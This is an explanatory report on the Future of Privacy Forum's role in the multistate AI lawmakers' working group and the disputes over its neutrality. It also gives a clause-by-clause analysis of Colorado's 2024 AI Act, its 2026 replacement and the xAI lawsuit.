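# Jules Polonetsky and the Future of Privacy Forum on the Colorado AI Act and US State AI Laws

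## Polonetsky, the Future of Privacy Forum and the state lawmakers' working group

Jules Polonetsky is the chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on privacy law and AI regulation. FPF brings together companies, academics, consumer advocates and officials, sends comments to federal agencies, and publishes analyses of state AI bills. From 2023 until February 2025 it also hosted the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, where state lawmakers of both parties heard from experts and compared legislative plans. Two members of the group coordinated their drafts, and one of the resulting bills became Colorado's AI law of 2024 (the 2024 Act), the first broad state AI statute. By early 2025 critics were accusing FPF of promoting such bills while calling itself neutral.

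Most of FPF's money is private. Its backers are corporations and foundations, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, and Polonetsky, answering those critics in February 2025, put the private share at over 90%. One of the critics, the policy writer Dean Ball, noted in Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* that the funders include nearly all of the big technology companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, though he did not claim that any of them supports the bills. Federal agencies supplied some of the rest. According to the online magazine UnHerd, the State Department gave $1 million, the National Science Foundation half that amount and the Energy Department $200,000.

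Polonetsky speaks for FPF as a whole, but his staff do the close reading of state bills. Tatiana Rice has done most of it, including FPF's May 2024 account of the Colorado law, and was the working group's contact for outside experts. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) surveyed the 2025 bills. By June 2026, Fortune (2026) was citing Justine Gluck as FPF's policy director.

The bills share a vocabulary. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. The company that built the software is the developer, and the hospital is the deployer. Hiring is a consequential decision, as are decisions about loans, housing, insurance or health care. According to the law blog Byte Back, the Colorado bill defines algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" disfavouring people because of age, race,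 sex, disability or another protected trait. Software that marks women down for being women is an example of differential treatment. "Impact" also covers rules that apply to everyone but disadvantage one group. For example, software that marks down everyone with a two-year gap in their work history may turn away many more mothers than fathers. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and it does not have to be intentional.

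Much of the political heat comes from that second idea. UnHerd's contributor saw in it a way of forcing diversity policy on AI companies. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, the Democrat who chaired the working group, defended the bills by pointing to a Lehigh University study in which Black mortgage applicants were likelier to be refused than white applicants with identical finances. (Strictly, that is different treatment, which makes it an easier case than disparate impact.)

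Congress had passed no general AI statute that would preempt, or displace, state law, so states were free to write their own rules. Companies faced the prospect of complying with many versions.

### How the working group ran

The idea came from the lawmakers. Maroney told Pluribus News in May 2023 that he planned to convene a group, and Polonetsky (2025) wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* that several state lawmakers asked FPF in 2023 to act as facilitator. Maroney said the plan grew out of earlier work on state privacy laws, when technology companies had complained about differing rules. He reasoned that if legislators agreed on common definitions early, each could still adapt the rest to their own state. Before the 2024 sessions, he told an audience of compliance professionals that aligned definitions would make it "a little easier for you guys to comply", according to IAPP's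 *What's next for US state-level AI legislation*.

More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting in September 2023. Byte Back counted nearly thirty states and seven meetings in this first round. The members' open letter dates their work together to 2022, presumably counting looser contacts before FPF became involved. In October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that the group had grown to over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. Any state legislator, state official or member of their staff could join, so the group's size reflects interest in AI but is little evidence of support for any particular bill.

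A steering committee of eleven chose the topics. Its members were Maroney, six other Democratic legislators, three Republican legislators (from Alaska, Florida and Texas) and an official of California's privacy agency. FPF helped the committee find speakers and provided what the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* called an administrative platform. The group alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions in which only lawmakers and their staff could take part. Participants in both followed the Chatham House Rule, which barred them from revealing who had said what, and FPF's version barred them from sharing details even with other FPF staff. FPF's member companies had no contact with the group unless the committee invited one of their experts to speak. These rules gave lawmakers some protection from FPF's funders, but they also left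 outsiders unable to check what FPF's staff did in the meetings.

The first common text came soon after the first seven meetings. According to Byte Back, Maroney and Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado Democrat who also sat on the steering committee, coordinated their drafting and circulated an early version to interested parties before their 2024 sessions opened. Maroney filed his bill, Connecticut Senate Bill 2, in early February and revised it several times. Rodriguez filed his on 10 April. It largely tracked the then-current Connecticut text, with some local changes such as letting Colorado's attorney general write rules. The Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's bill on 24 April, but the House never voted on it after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Colorado's legislature passed its version on 8 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it despite publicly expressing misgivings.

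FPF had said publicly that the group did not aim to advance specific proposals, though individual members might release their own model bills. By the end of 2024 that distinction had become less clear. In IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024), some sixty lawmakers from 32 states wrote, under the group's name, that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and would publish draft models by early January. They added that no member had to endorse another member's model.

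The group then took comments on the drafts. On 27 January 2025, Bethany Abbate spoke for a software industry association about the model bill, Connecticut's variation on it and a separate Texas bill (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025). She asked for narrower definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "substantial factor", and wanted deployers rather than developers to be responsible for telling consumers about AI. The privacy group EPIC also addressed the lawmakers that month on the Connecticut and Texas bills, but asked for broad definitions and a right for individuals to sue. FPF seems to have kept its promise of speakers with diverse views, at least in the sessions with a public record.

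### The dispute over neutrality

The quarrel became public on 24 January 2025, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Polonetsky on social media about FPF's role in promoting the bills. Polonetsky answered that FPF was a "neutral facilitator". This account comes from *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*, a news article partially reposted by R Street, itself a party to the argument. UnHerd's piece also appeared on 24 January, and Ball's essay followed in February. On 25 February Polonetsky published a statement on FPF's website rejecting the criticism and withdrawing FPF from the group. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican chairing the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to him on 7 April making many of the same charges. Polonetsky's replies below predate that letter.

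Ball made the fullest case that FPF had taken sides. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination, and that the bills worked in similar ways and often used identical language. FPF staff had written broadly supportive op-eds, and legislators had thanked them in public. He conceded that nobody could say who had led the effort, but he could not believe that FPF had been entirely neutral. Polonetsky said in January and again in February that lawmakers set the agenda and that FPF neither drafted bills nor pressed for any approach.

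The identical language is weaker evidence of FPF's influence than it seems, because the two senators' shared draft explains much of it. The staff's activity is harder to dismiss. In its 2024 report on state bills, FPF said it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". A month after Colorado's bill passed, FPF named Maroney to the leadership council of its AI centre, an appointment his party announced in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum* (2024). None of this shows that FPF drafted anything. But an organisation can be neutral about a bill's wording and still take a side on whether states should pass one, and Polonetsky himself hoped the meetings would lead to "more convergent approaches". Such a forum was much more useful to a legislator who wanted a common bill than to one who wanted no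 bill.

In March 2025, after Virginia's governor vetoed one of these bills, Thierer criticized the working group for pushing "copycat" measures in about a dozen states. He did not mention FPF. He argued mainly that civil rights and consumer protection law already covered real cases of discrimination, and that the bills would burden companies before anyone had proved a harm. Consumer groups thought the same bills were too weak, because a company could escape many of the duties by having a person review the software's output. According to the article that R Street reposted, the working group's efforts were also actively endorsed by Workday, a maker of hiring software then facing a discrimination suit over one of its tools, which complicates the picture of FPF as prime mover.

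Cruz's office and Polonetsky contradict each other about FPF's role in the Texas bill. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee, had introduced the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz's office called FPF "a key player" in its creation. A footnote to Cruz's letter lists the Texas, Virginia and Colorado measures as "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance". The footnote cites no source for the assistance, and only the Colorado measure was law by then. Polonetsky had already written that FPF "did not play any role" in the Texas bill and had taken no position on it. He said Capriglione had worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group once led by President Trump's agriculture secretary, and had held his own local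 hearings.

The verifiable facts fall between the two accounts. Capriglione helped steer a group that FPF hosted, and the group heard testimony on his bill while FPF was still its facilitator. Polonetsky's denial of "any role" was therefore broader than it needed to be. But the testimony came after the bill existed, and a committee seat is poor evidence of who wrote the text, so Cruz's stronger claim that FPF helped create the bill remains unproven.

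The critics also said that FPF was importing European regulation. Ball pointed to Virginia's bill, which exempted software that would "perform a narrow procedural task" or "improve the result of a previously completed human activity". Both phrases appear word for word in the European Union's AI Act. He found looser parallels in the impact assessments, the written reviews of risk that both texts require of some deployers. Polonetsky replied that FPF does not work to bring European-style rules to the states, and that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the model would not suit the United States. The think tank CSIS compared the two texts in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* and judged the similarities superficial and "hugely outweighed by differences". Somebody plainly copied some clauses, but the ones Ball matched word for word are exemptions, which narrow the law, and they do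 not show who copied them.

Cruz accused FPF in his press release of having used federal grants to advocate for state AI laws. In his letter, he more cautiously asked "to what extent" the grants had influenced that work. Polonetsky had said that the grants paid for training on cross-border data flows and for work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing it. He had also said that FPF neither sought nor received grants for the working group or for any other work on state legislation. If that is right, the accusation in the press release is wrong, and Cruz offered no payment record to contradict Polonetsky.

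Cruz had better evidence on a smaller point, that FPF had edited its description of the grants. In February 2024 FPF had announced two of them under a headline about advancing President Biden's executive order on AI. After President Trump rescinded the order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, FPF changed the headline to one about privacy technologies and removed the references to equity. Cruz cited an archived copy of the original. UnHerd had reported similar deletions in January, and Polonetsky did not address them in his February statement. The edits suggest that FPF was worried about its standing with the new administration, but they don't prove that it misspent money. Cruz asked FPF to provide, by 21 April, a list of every page it had changed since election day, records of its AI meetings and the names of staff who had worked with the group.

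Polonetsky said he left the group because he did not want mistaken ideas about it to "create any misperceptions about the larger mission of FPF". Cruz wondered whether Trump's orders were the real cause. The two explanations could both be true, since an organisation that depends on the trust of both parties has reason to fear a fight with the one in power.

The lawmakers carried on without FPF. In May 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025), the multistate group was seeking Republican support against a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, a member of the steering committee under FPF, argued that states should be "the laboratories of innovation" in governing AI. That September, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a State AI Policy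 Forum for legislators and their staff. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) described a neutral venue with a steering committee of legislators, an advisory council of academics, and sessions under the Chatham House Rule. Apart from the advisory council, the design was similar to FPF's. Kshirsagar presented the forum as a new venture, as did Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges*, which said it was meant to give legislators a fresh start.

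## What Colorado's 2024 AI law required and how FPF read it

Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act on 17 May 2024. Its main duties were to begin on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed that date and then repealed the Act before it took effect. Senator Rodriguez had modelled it on Connecticut Senate Bill 2. Rice (2026), in *SB 189*, described its aim as reducing the risk of discriminatory outcomes when companies use AI to make important decisions about people. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave FPF's fullest reading of the law. Their summary is mostly reliable, but it differs in several places from the enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024).

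### Which systems the Act covered

Nearly all the duties concerned high-risk AI systems. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident obtained any of eight things, or on their cost or terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

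A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The definition included any prediction or recommendation about a person used as a basis for the decision.

Suppose a Colorado resident applies for a bookkeeping job at a company with 200 staff. The company uses a vendor's screening tool, which ranks her 61st of 80 applicants, partly because of a two-year gap in her work history. The hiring manager interviews the top ten and rejects the rest. A higher ranking would have got her an interview, so the tool was a substantial factor in the decision, even though the manager made it. Under the law, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

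The bill as introduced might have missed this case because it covered only systems that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, for such decisions. At a Senate committee hearing on 24 April 2024, the software trade group BSA (2024) praised the focus on high-risk uses, but the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected that a vendor could easily avoid the law by stating in its marketing that the tool was not meant to be a main factor in any decision. CDT asked for a definition covering any use of AI that could alter the outcome, and the enacted wording comes close to that.

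Industry thought the result too broad. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), the Colorado Technology Association complained that the definition of AI could describe all software. Thirteen civil society groups answered this kind of objection in the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a presentation to the state's AI task force. They correctly pointed out that the general definition of AI mattered by itself only for a separate duty to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, and that everything else depended on the narrower definition of a high-risk system.

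(Rice and colleagues wrote that the chatbot duty applied to any entity using consumer-facing AI. The statute placed it on "a deployer or other developer", and it defined a deployer as a user of a high-risk system. Read literally, a shop that merely bought a customer-service chatbot owed no notice.)

The Act also listed 18 excluded technologies, among them calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, but each lost its exclusion once it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The list changed very little, and Rice and colleagues suspected that Rodriguez had included it to win support. Another exclusion, which had no such condition, covered any system intended to "perform a narrow procedural task", a phrase the Act left undefined. Consumer Reports warned that companies might describe résumé screening that way. The vendor in the example could try to do so, although ranking people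 by suitability is much harder to call procedural than converting their résumés to a common format.

### What developers owed

The vendor had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the tool's "intended and contracted uses". That limit partly addresses the concern of Logan Cerkovnik, a Denver start-up founder quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). He feared liability if a customer misused his company's general-purpose tool, for instance by uploading résumés to it. The duty of care would not have covered that use if his company had neither intended nor contracted for it.

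The vendor also had to give the employer documentation covering the tool's foreseeable and known harmful uses, the kinds of data behind it, its limitations, how the vendor had tested it for performance and discrimination, and how the employer should monitor it. As far as feasible, the vendor had to supply whatever else the employer needed for its own impact assessment. BSA objected that only the deployer can say how to monitor a system, because only the deployer knows how people use it once it is running. The Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, added that a developer might not know its system's intended outputs, though one would expect a developer to know them.

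The vendor had to summarise, on its website or in a public inventory, the high-risk systems it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. It could withhold trade secrets from any of these disclosures.

The most disputed duty was to disclose risks of discrimination. If the vendor's later tests showed that the penalty for career gaps was probably causing unlawful discrimination against mothers, the vendor had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and to every customer it knew to be using the tool. A credible report of discrimination from the employer also started the 90-day period. Rice and colleagues noted that Connecticut's bill would not have required this disclosure to the attorney general.

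BSA wanted Colorado to drop the duty, arguing that one customer's discriminatory use does not make every other use discriminatory. That objection is fair when the fault lies in how a single employer set its cut-off, but not when the fault is built into the product, like the gap penalty, because other employers would be relying on the same scoring. Rice and colleagues raised the more practical concern that a developer might struggle to distinguish bias against one person, which it would have to report case by case, from an illegal pattern affecting a whole group.

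### What deployers owed

The employer's duty of reasonable care was wider than the vendor's. Rice and colleagues described both duties as limited to intended and contracted uses, but the statute applied that limit only to developers. If the employer had used the hiring tool to decide whom to lay off, the employer might have been responsible for that use even though the vendor was not.

Before using the tool, the employer needed a risk management program that named the people and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. The program had to be reasonable given the employer's size, the sensitivity of its data, and a recognised standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

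The employer then had to complete an impact assessment of the tool and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Each assessment had to describe the tool's purpose, data, known limitations, discrimination risks and safeguards. The employer also had to review the tool every year for actual discrimination, report any it found to the attorney general within 90 days, and publish a summary of its systems online. CDT wanted independent auditors to carry out the assessments, arguing that some vendors had published misleading ones. The enacted law let employers do the assessments themselves or hire a contractor.

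The applicant had rights at two points. Before the decision, the employer had to tell her that it was using the tool, what the tool was for and how to contact the company. It also had to describe the tool in plain language and mention any right she had under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of profiling. After rejecting her, it owed her:

- the principal reasons, including how far and in what way the tool had contributed, and the type and source of the data
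- a chance to correct wrong personal data, such as a misread date that had created the career gap
- an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

According to CDT, the bill as introduced did not require an explanation after a decision. Legislators added that requirement and adopted CDT's proposed rules for delivering notices almost word for word, including a requirement that companies write in every language they ordinarily use with customers. The civil society coalition still called the advance notice "barebones" because the employer did not have to say what the tool measured or why that mattered for the job.

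The Colorado Technology Association objected that people could appeal a decision "simply because it was adverse". That is an accurate reading, and in the example it would allow up to 79 appeals over one vacancy. The alternative would be to require the applicant to show signs of discrimination first, which she could hardly do without seeing how the tool had ranked everyone else.

FPF was less exact about when a company could refuse an appeal. *A First for AI*, FPF's blog post summarising the brief, said a company might not have to offer an appeal if it was not technically feasible. Under the statute, infeasibility removed only the requirement for human review. A company could refuse the appeal itself only if it was not in the consumer's best interest, for example because delay could endanger life. The brief came closer to the statute, treating both as exceptions to human review. Neither exception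 would have helped the bookkeeper's employer much, since a manager could read the résumé and the delay would not endanger anyone's life.

### Small employers and other exemptions

FPF's documents differ on which small deployers were exempt. Rice's *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* gave the limit as 50 or fewer full-time employees, while the July brief gave it as fewer than fifty. The Colorado General Assembly enacted "fewer than fifty full-time equivalent employees", so a company with exactly 50 was not exempt. Both FPF documents left out the word "equivalent", which normally means that two half-time workers count as one. The cheat sheet also mentioned a 45-day deadline for answering consumers' requests that does not appear in the enacted law. It cites the bill's section numbers from before enactment, which may explain its errors about the employee limit and the deadline.

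A small deployer could skip the risk management program, the impact assessment and the website statement, but it still had to use reasonable care, give notices and reasons, and offer appeals. To qualify for these exemptions, it also could not train the system on its own data, and it had to use the system only in ways the developer had disclosed and give consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. The employer in the example had 200 staff, far too many to qualify.

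The headcount limit for small deployers drew criticism from several sides. DLA Piper (2024) reported that Polis's signing statement called the exceptions "narrow", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that compliance costs would keep small businesses from using AI. The coalition thought the threshold far higher than those in other civil rights and labour laws. Rice and colleagues noted that headcount may not reflect a system's risk, and pointed to a California bill that also counted the people affected. A letting agency with 40 staff that screened thousands of tenants a year could have avoided the impact assessment in Colorado, but not under California's bill.

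Other exemptions covered insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms, banks under equally strict AI rules, systems approved by a federal agency, and some health care recommendations that took effect only if a provider acted on them. Anyone claiming an exemption had to prove that it applied.

### Reasonable care or strict liability

Rice and colleagues contrasted the Act with proposals in California and the District of Columbia that would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright. They wrote that because Colorado imposed a duty of care, it likely did not impose strict liability, which makes a company liable for harm however careful it has been. Enforcers might instead apply a "proportionality test", weighing the circumstances and industry standards.

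The Act's text supports them on strict liability. The employer had to guard against risks it knew of or could reasonably foresee, so an unforeseeable effect would not have put it in breach. No provision made it unlawful for an AI system to cause discriminatory treatment or a disparate impact, although an article from the National Association of Attorneys General described the Act that way.

The proportionality test is more of a guess, because the phrase isn't in the statute. Its closest equivalent is the list of considerations for the risk management program, such as the deployer's size. That list did not govern the duty of care as a whole, but it would have affected it indirectly through the Act's rebuttable presumption. If a company met its other obligations, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

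The duties to notify people and keep records carried no general standard of care, which also limits FPF's point, though the brief doesn't mention it. An employer with a perfectly fair tool would still have broken the law if it forgot to tell the applicant about the tool.

Industry and civil society attacked the standard from opposite sides. The Consumer Technology Association called it vague because what is reasonable now may not be once the technology changes. The coalition said a duty of care held software to a laxer standard than ordinary discrimination law, even though one biased system could harm thousands of people. In EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state's AI Act* (2024), the same number of groups called for a complete prohibition. Their criticism was fair of the Act taken alone, but existing civil rights law would still have applied, and a careful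 employer could have lost a case under it.

### Disparate impact and the governor's reservations

Rice and colleagues concluded that the Act appeared to cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. They are almost certainly right, because the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination includes the word "impact."

In his signing statement, quoted by Route Fifty, Polis objected that the bill regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", whereas discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct. He encouraged legislators to re-examine the idea before the law took effect.

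He overstated the break with existing law, at least for hiring. The coalition answered that the Supreme Court had rejected an intent requirement fifty years earlier (evidently in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case). CDT pointed out that federal employment regulators had already said companies could be liable for the disparate impact of AI hiring tools.

Rice and colleagues thought the word "unlawful" in the definition might signal that Rodriguez did not mean to expand civil rights law. On that reading, an impact counted as algorithmic discrimination only if some other law already forbade it. If the employer could show that an unbroken work history was necessary for bookkeeping, the gap penalty might have been lawful under employment law, and so not algorithmic discrimination. The reading is plausible but was never tested. A 2025 bill would have made it explicit by defining algorithmic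 discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, according to Privacy Daily's *Bill Updating Colorado AI Law Includes New Privacy Risk Requirement* (2025).

Polis also raised wider concerns about a "complex compliance regime", state rules that might hold back innovation, and "a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI systems only". CDT had also warned against separate standards, but because it feared the AI standard would be weaker. The attorney general's office likewise testified that the bill might have too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

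The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group that asked Polis for a veto, argued that nobody can always pinpoint the source of a discriminatory result, which may be the training data or the person who approves the decision. This argument is stronger against a ban than against a duty of care, under which each company is judged by what it did about the risks it could foresee.

### Who chose the test for bias

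The Act required deployers to look for discrimination but did not specify how to measure it. Critics had faulted New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, for imposing undeveloped standards or unsuitable metrics. Rice and colleagues wrote that Colorado avoided this problem by letting deployers choose how to measure discrimination.

The choice of metric can determine whether a test finds a gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the tool shortlists 40 of the men and 24 of the women. Comparing those rates suggests a serious problem. But suppose 50 of the men and 30 of the women were qualified, and everyone shortlisted was among them. The tool then picked 80% of the qualified people in each group, so a test restricted to them finds no gap. An employer free to choose could report only the second result. Civil society advocates had this sort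 of leeway in mind, and FPF asked in its blog post whether some metrics would be unreasonable. The attorney general could have narrowed the choice by making rules on the content of impact assessments.

FPF's comparison also left out what the coalition considered New York's main failure. The coalition cited a study finding that companies had almost totally ignored the city's law. It blamed weak enforcement and a definition limited to tools that replace or dominate human judgement, which let employers decide for themselves that they were not covered. Better metrics would not have fixed this. Colorado's broad definition of "substantial factor" was the more relevant improvement. FPF was right that the Act avoided one of New York's faults, but that fault was probably less important.

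### Enforcement and the questions FPF left open

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, though the introduced bill had also given that power to district attorneys. Each violation counted as an unfair trade practice and carried a penalty of up to $20,000, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The rejected applicant could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the Act. BSA welcomed having a single enforcer because it thought enforcement would be more consistent. CDT thought public officials had too few staff to deter companies and wanted individuals to be able to sue.

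A company had an affirmative defence if it could prove that it had corrected its own violation and complied with a recognised risk framework. The employer would meet the first condition if its internal review uncovered the problem with the gap penalty and it fixed the problem. Rice and colleagues wrote that NIST's framework would suffice for the second, but the statute required both that framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Other frameworks qualified if they were at least as strict as the Act or if the attorney general had designated them. The coalition wanted the defence limited to inadvertent violations affecting fewer than 100 people.

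FPF's brief ended with three questions about how the Act would fit with civil rights laws. One was whether an employer sued under those laws could use its compliance with the Act as a defence. The statute largely settled this, since the presumption and the affirmative defence applied "only to an enforcement action brought by the attorney general". The employer might still have offered its assessments as evidence of what it had done, but they would have had no special legal force.

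FPF also asked whether individuals could use information disclosed under the Act to pursue their existing rights. The Act did not affect other legal claims or stop the applicant from taking her statement of reasons to a lawyer. The impact assessment would have been harder to get, because the employer did not have to give it to her and any copy held by the attorney general was exempt from public records requests.

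It remained unclear whether the attorney general could bring two discrimination claims over the same conduct, one under each law. Rice and colleagues called this a potential double jeopardy problem. Double jeopardy is mainly a criminal law term, but it was reasonable to worry that a company might be penalized twice for the same wrong. The statute does not resolve the question. Rice and colleagues expected that litigation might have to, but the Act never took effect, so no court had to decide.

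## How Colorado and Connecticut turned to narrower laws

Colorado's leaders wanted to change the 2024 Act almost as soon as Polis signed it. In June 2024 he and others published a letter about how to "minimize unintended consequences associated with its implementation". Legislators tried and failed to amend the Act in their regular 2025 session. That May, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, a US senator, two US representatives and the mayor of Denver asked legislators to delay it until January 2027, as xAI (2026) recounted in a court complaint. Polis then called a special session, partly to consider amendments. Legislators still couldn't agree on substantive changes, but they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

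Polis next convened a working group, which unanimously backed a set of revisions. Rice described their aim as balancing consumer protection with lighter duties for business. Weeks later Rodriguez put most of the revisions into Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act). After two years of argument, the bill moved quickly. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Rodriguez introduced it on 1 May, the Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), attributed the change partly to industry's complaints that the old law was too complex and burdensome, and partly to a lawsuit.

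### The xAI lawsuit and the order of 27 April

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026, making six constitutional claims. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarizes the main ones. xAI said the 2024 Act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination also made an exception for uses meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI argued that this exception wrote discrimination into the law.

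The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. The department argued that a company told to prevent disparities would adjust its system by race or sex until the disparities disappeared. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the department concluded that the Act compelled companies to discriminate.

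A nervous company might well respond like that, but the Act required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, and companies could comply in other ways. For example, an employer could stop penalising career gaps because they have no bearing on bookkeeping, and would then be applying the same rule to men and women. No court has ruled on the argument.

On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint motion to suspend the case. Because the parties had agreed, he did not have to consider whether the Act was constitutional, and his order is a stay rather than an injunction. Weiser may not investigate or take other enforcement action over violations of the 2024 Act, or of any replacement passed in that session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction motion. xAI has yet to file that motion. The order protects every company and covers the 2026 Act.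 Rice's chart comparing the two laws mentioned only Weiser's statement that he would not enforce the law until he had finished making rules, which is a shorter pause than the one the court ordered.

Accounts of the deadline for xAI's motion differ. The order gives xAI 28 days from the "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" replacing or amending it, which can mean the adoption of a new law or of rules under a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the motion was due 28 days after the new law, by 11 June, and HR Dive (2026) also took new legislation to be one of two possible triggers. The second reading fits the docket better, because by 16 November xAI had filed no motion and no entry indicated that it was late.

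If Weiser adopts his rules on 31 December 2026, xAI will have until 28 January to file, and the protection will last until two weeks after the court rules. Companies that break the new law before then will be safe from him even if xAI loses. If xAI never files, the order has no end date, and somebody would have to ask the court to lift it. xAI might not file, because the 2026 Act drops most of what it objected to. EPIC suggested in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that some or all of the claims may now be moot.

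The order also covered a gap left by the new law's drafting. The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* postpones nearly all of its provisions, apparently including the repeal of the old ones, until 1 January 2027. No clause moves the old duties from their start date of 30 June 2026, so the text, read literally, left them in force for six months. In August the Colorado Department of Law (2026) even cited the 2024 Act's rulemaking section as part of its authority for new rules. Rice and EPIC both described the bill as delaying the old law until January, which was surely the intention, and only the attorney general could have enforced the old law anyway.

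### What the 2026 Act removed and kept

The 2026 Act regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output used in decisions about individuals. Most duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. Under the 2024 Act it was enough that the output was capable of altering the outcome. Now it must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. (Rice's chart quotes only the first half of this test.)

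The bookkeeping applicant from the earlier example meets both tests, since her rank of 61st kept her from an interview. The tests would give different results if the manager had read all 80 résumés and chosen the same ten people whatever the software produced, because the ranking could have altered the result but didn't.

Companies' duties changed much more. Companies no longer have a duty of reasonable care, and they no longer have to run risk management programs, complete impact assessments, publish statements about their AI systems or report discrimination to the attorney general. Vendors still have to tell customers about a tool's uses, training data and limitations, and both vendors and customers must keep records for three years. Rice described the remaining requirements as "limited transparency".

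The notice an applicant receives before the decision becomes less detailed. The employer can provide it through a prominent link on its careers page, and only has to disclose that it uses such a tool and how to find out more. If the employer rejects her, it has 30 days to send her a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's role in it. She can then ask for the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used.

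The statute no longer requires the employer to give her the principal reasons for the decision. A letter explaining that software ranked the candidates and the manager interviewed the top ten might satisfy it without mentioning her career gap. She has a right to have a misread date corrected, but not the score itself.

She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the software. The reviewer must also be able to find out the main factors behind the ranking, although nobody has to tell the applicant what they were. These requirements are more exact than the old law's, but the employer now has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act required one unless it was technically infeasible. With 79 rejected candidates for one job, an employer could plausibly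 argue that reviewing them all would cost too much. This partly addresses industry's old complaint that anyone could appeal merely because they had lost.

Rice's statement that the bill narrowed these rights by largely limiting them to adverse decisions is misleading, because her own chart lists explanation, correction and appeal as adverse-decision rights under the 2024 Act too. The new law instead cut the information given before a decision.

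EPIC objected mainly to the loss of the testing requirements, which seems to me the new law's most serious drawback. An applicant who learns that software ranked her 61st still can't tell whether it marks down mothers in general, because that pattern appears only when someone compares many people's results. The 2024 Act required the employer to check for it every year. Under the 2026 Act, she can sue using existing discrimination law, but she may have to find the pattern herself.

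EPIC also objected that individuals cannot sue under the new law, though they could not have sued under the old one either.

### Where FPF thought the new law might be stricter

Rice thought the bill's definition of a consequential decision was "potentially broader" than the old one, because it covered decisions that "relate to" a job, a loan or another listed subject, whether or not they had a material legal or similarly significant effect. She added that it seemed to apply more explicitly to pricing based on personal data.

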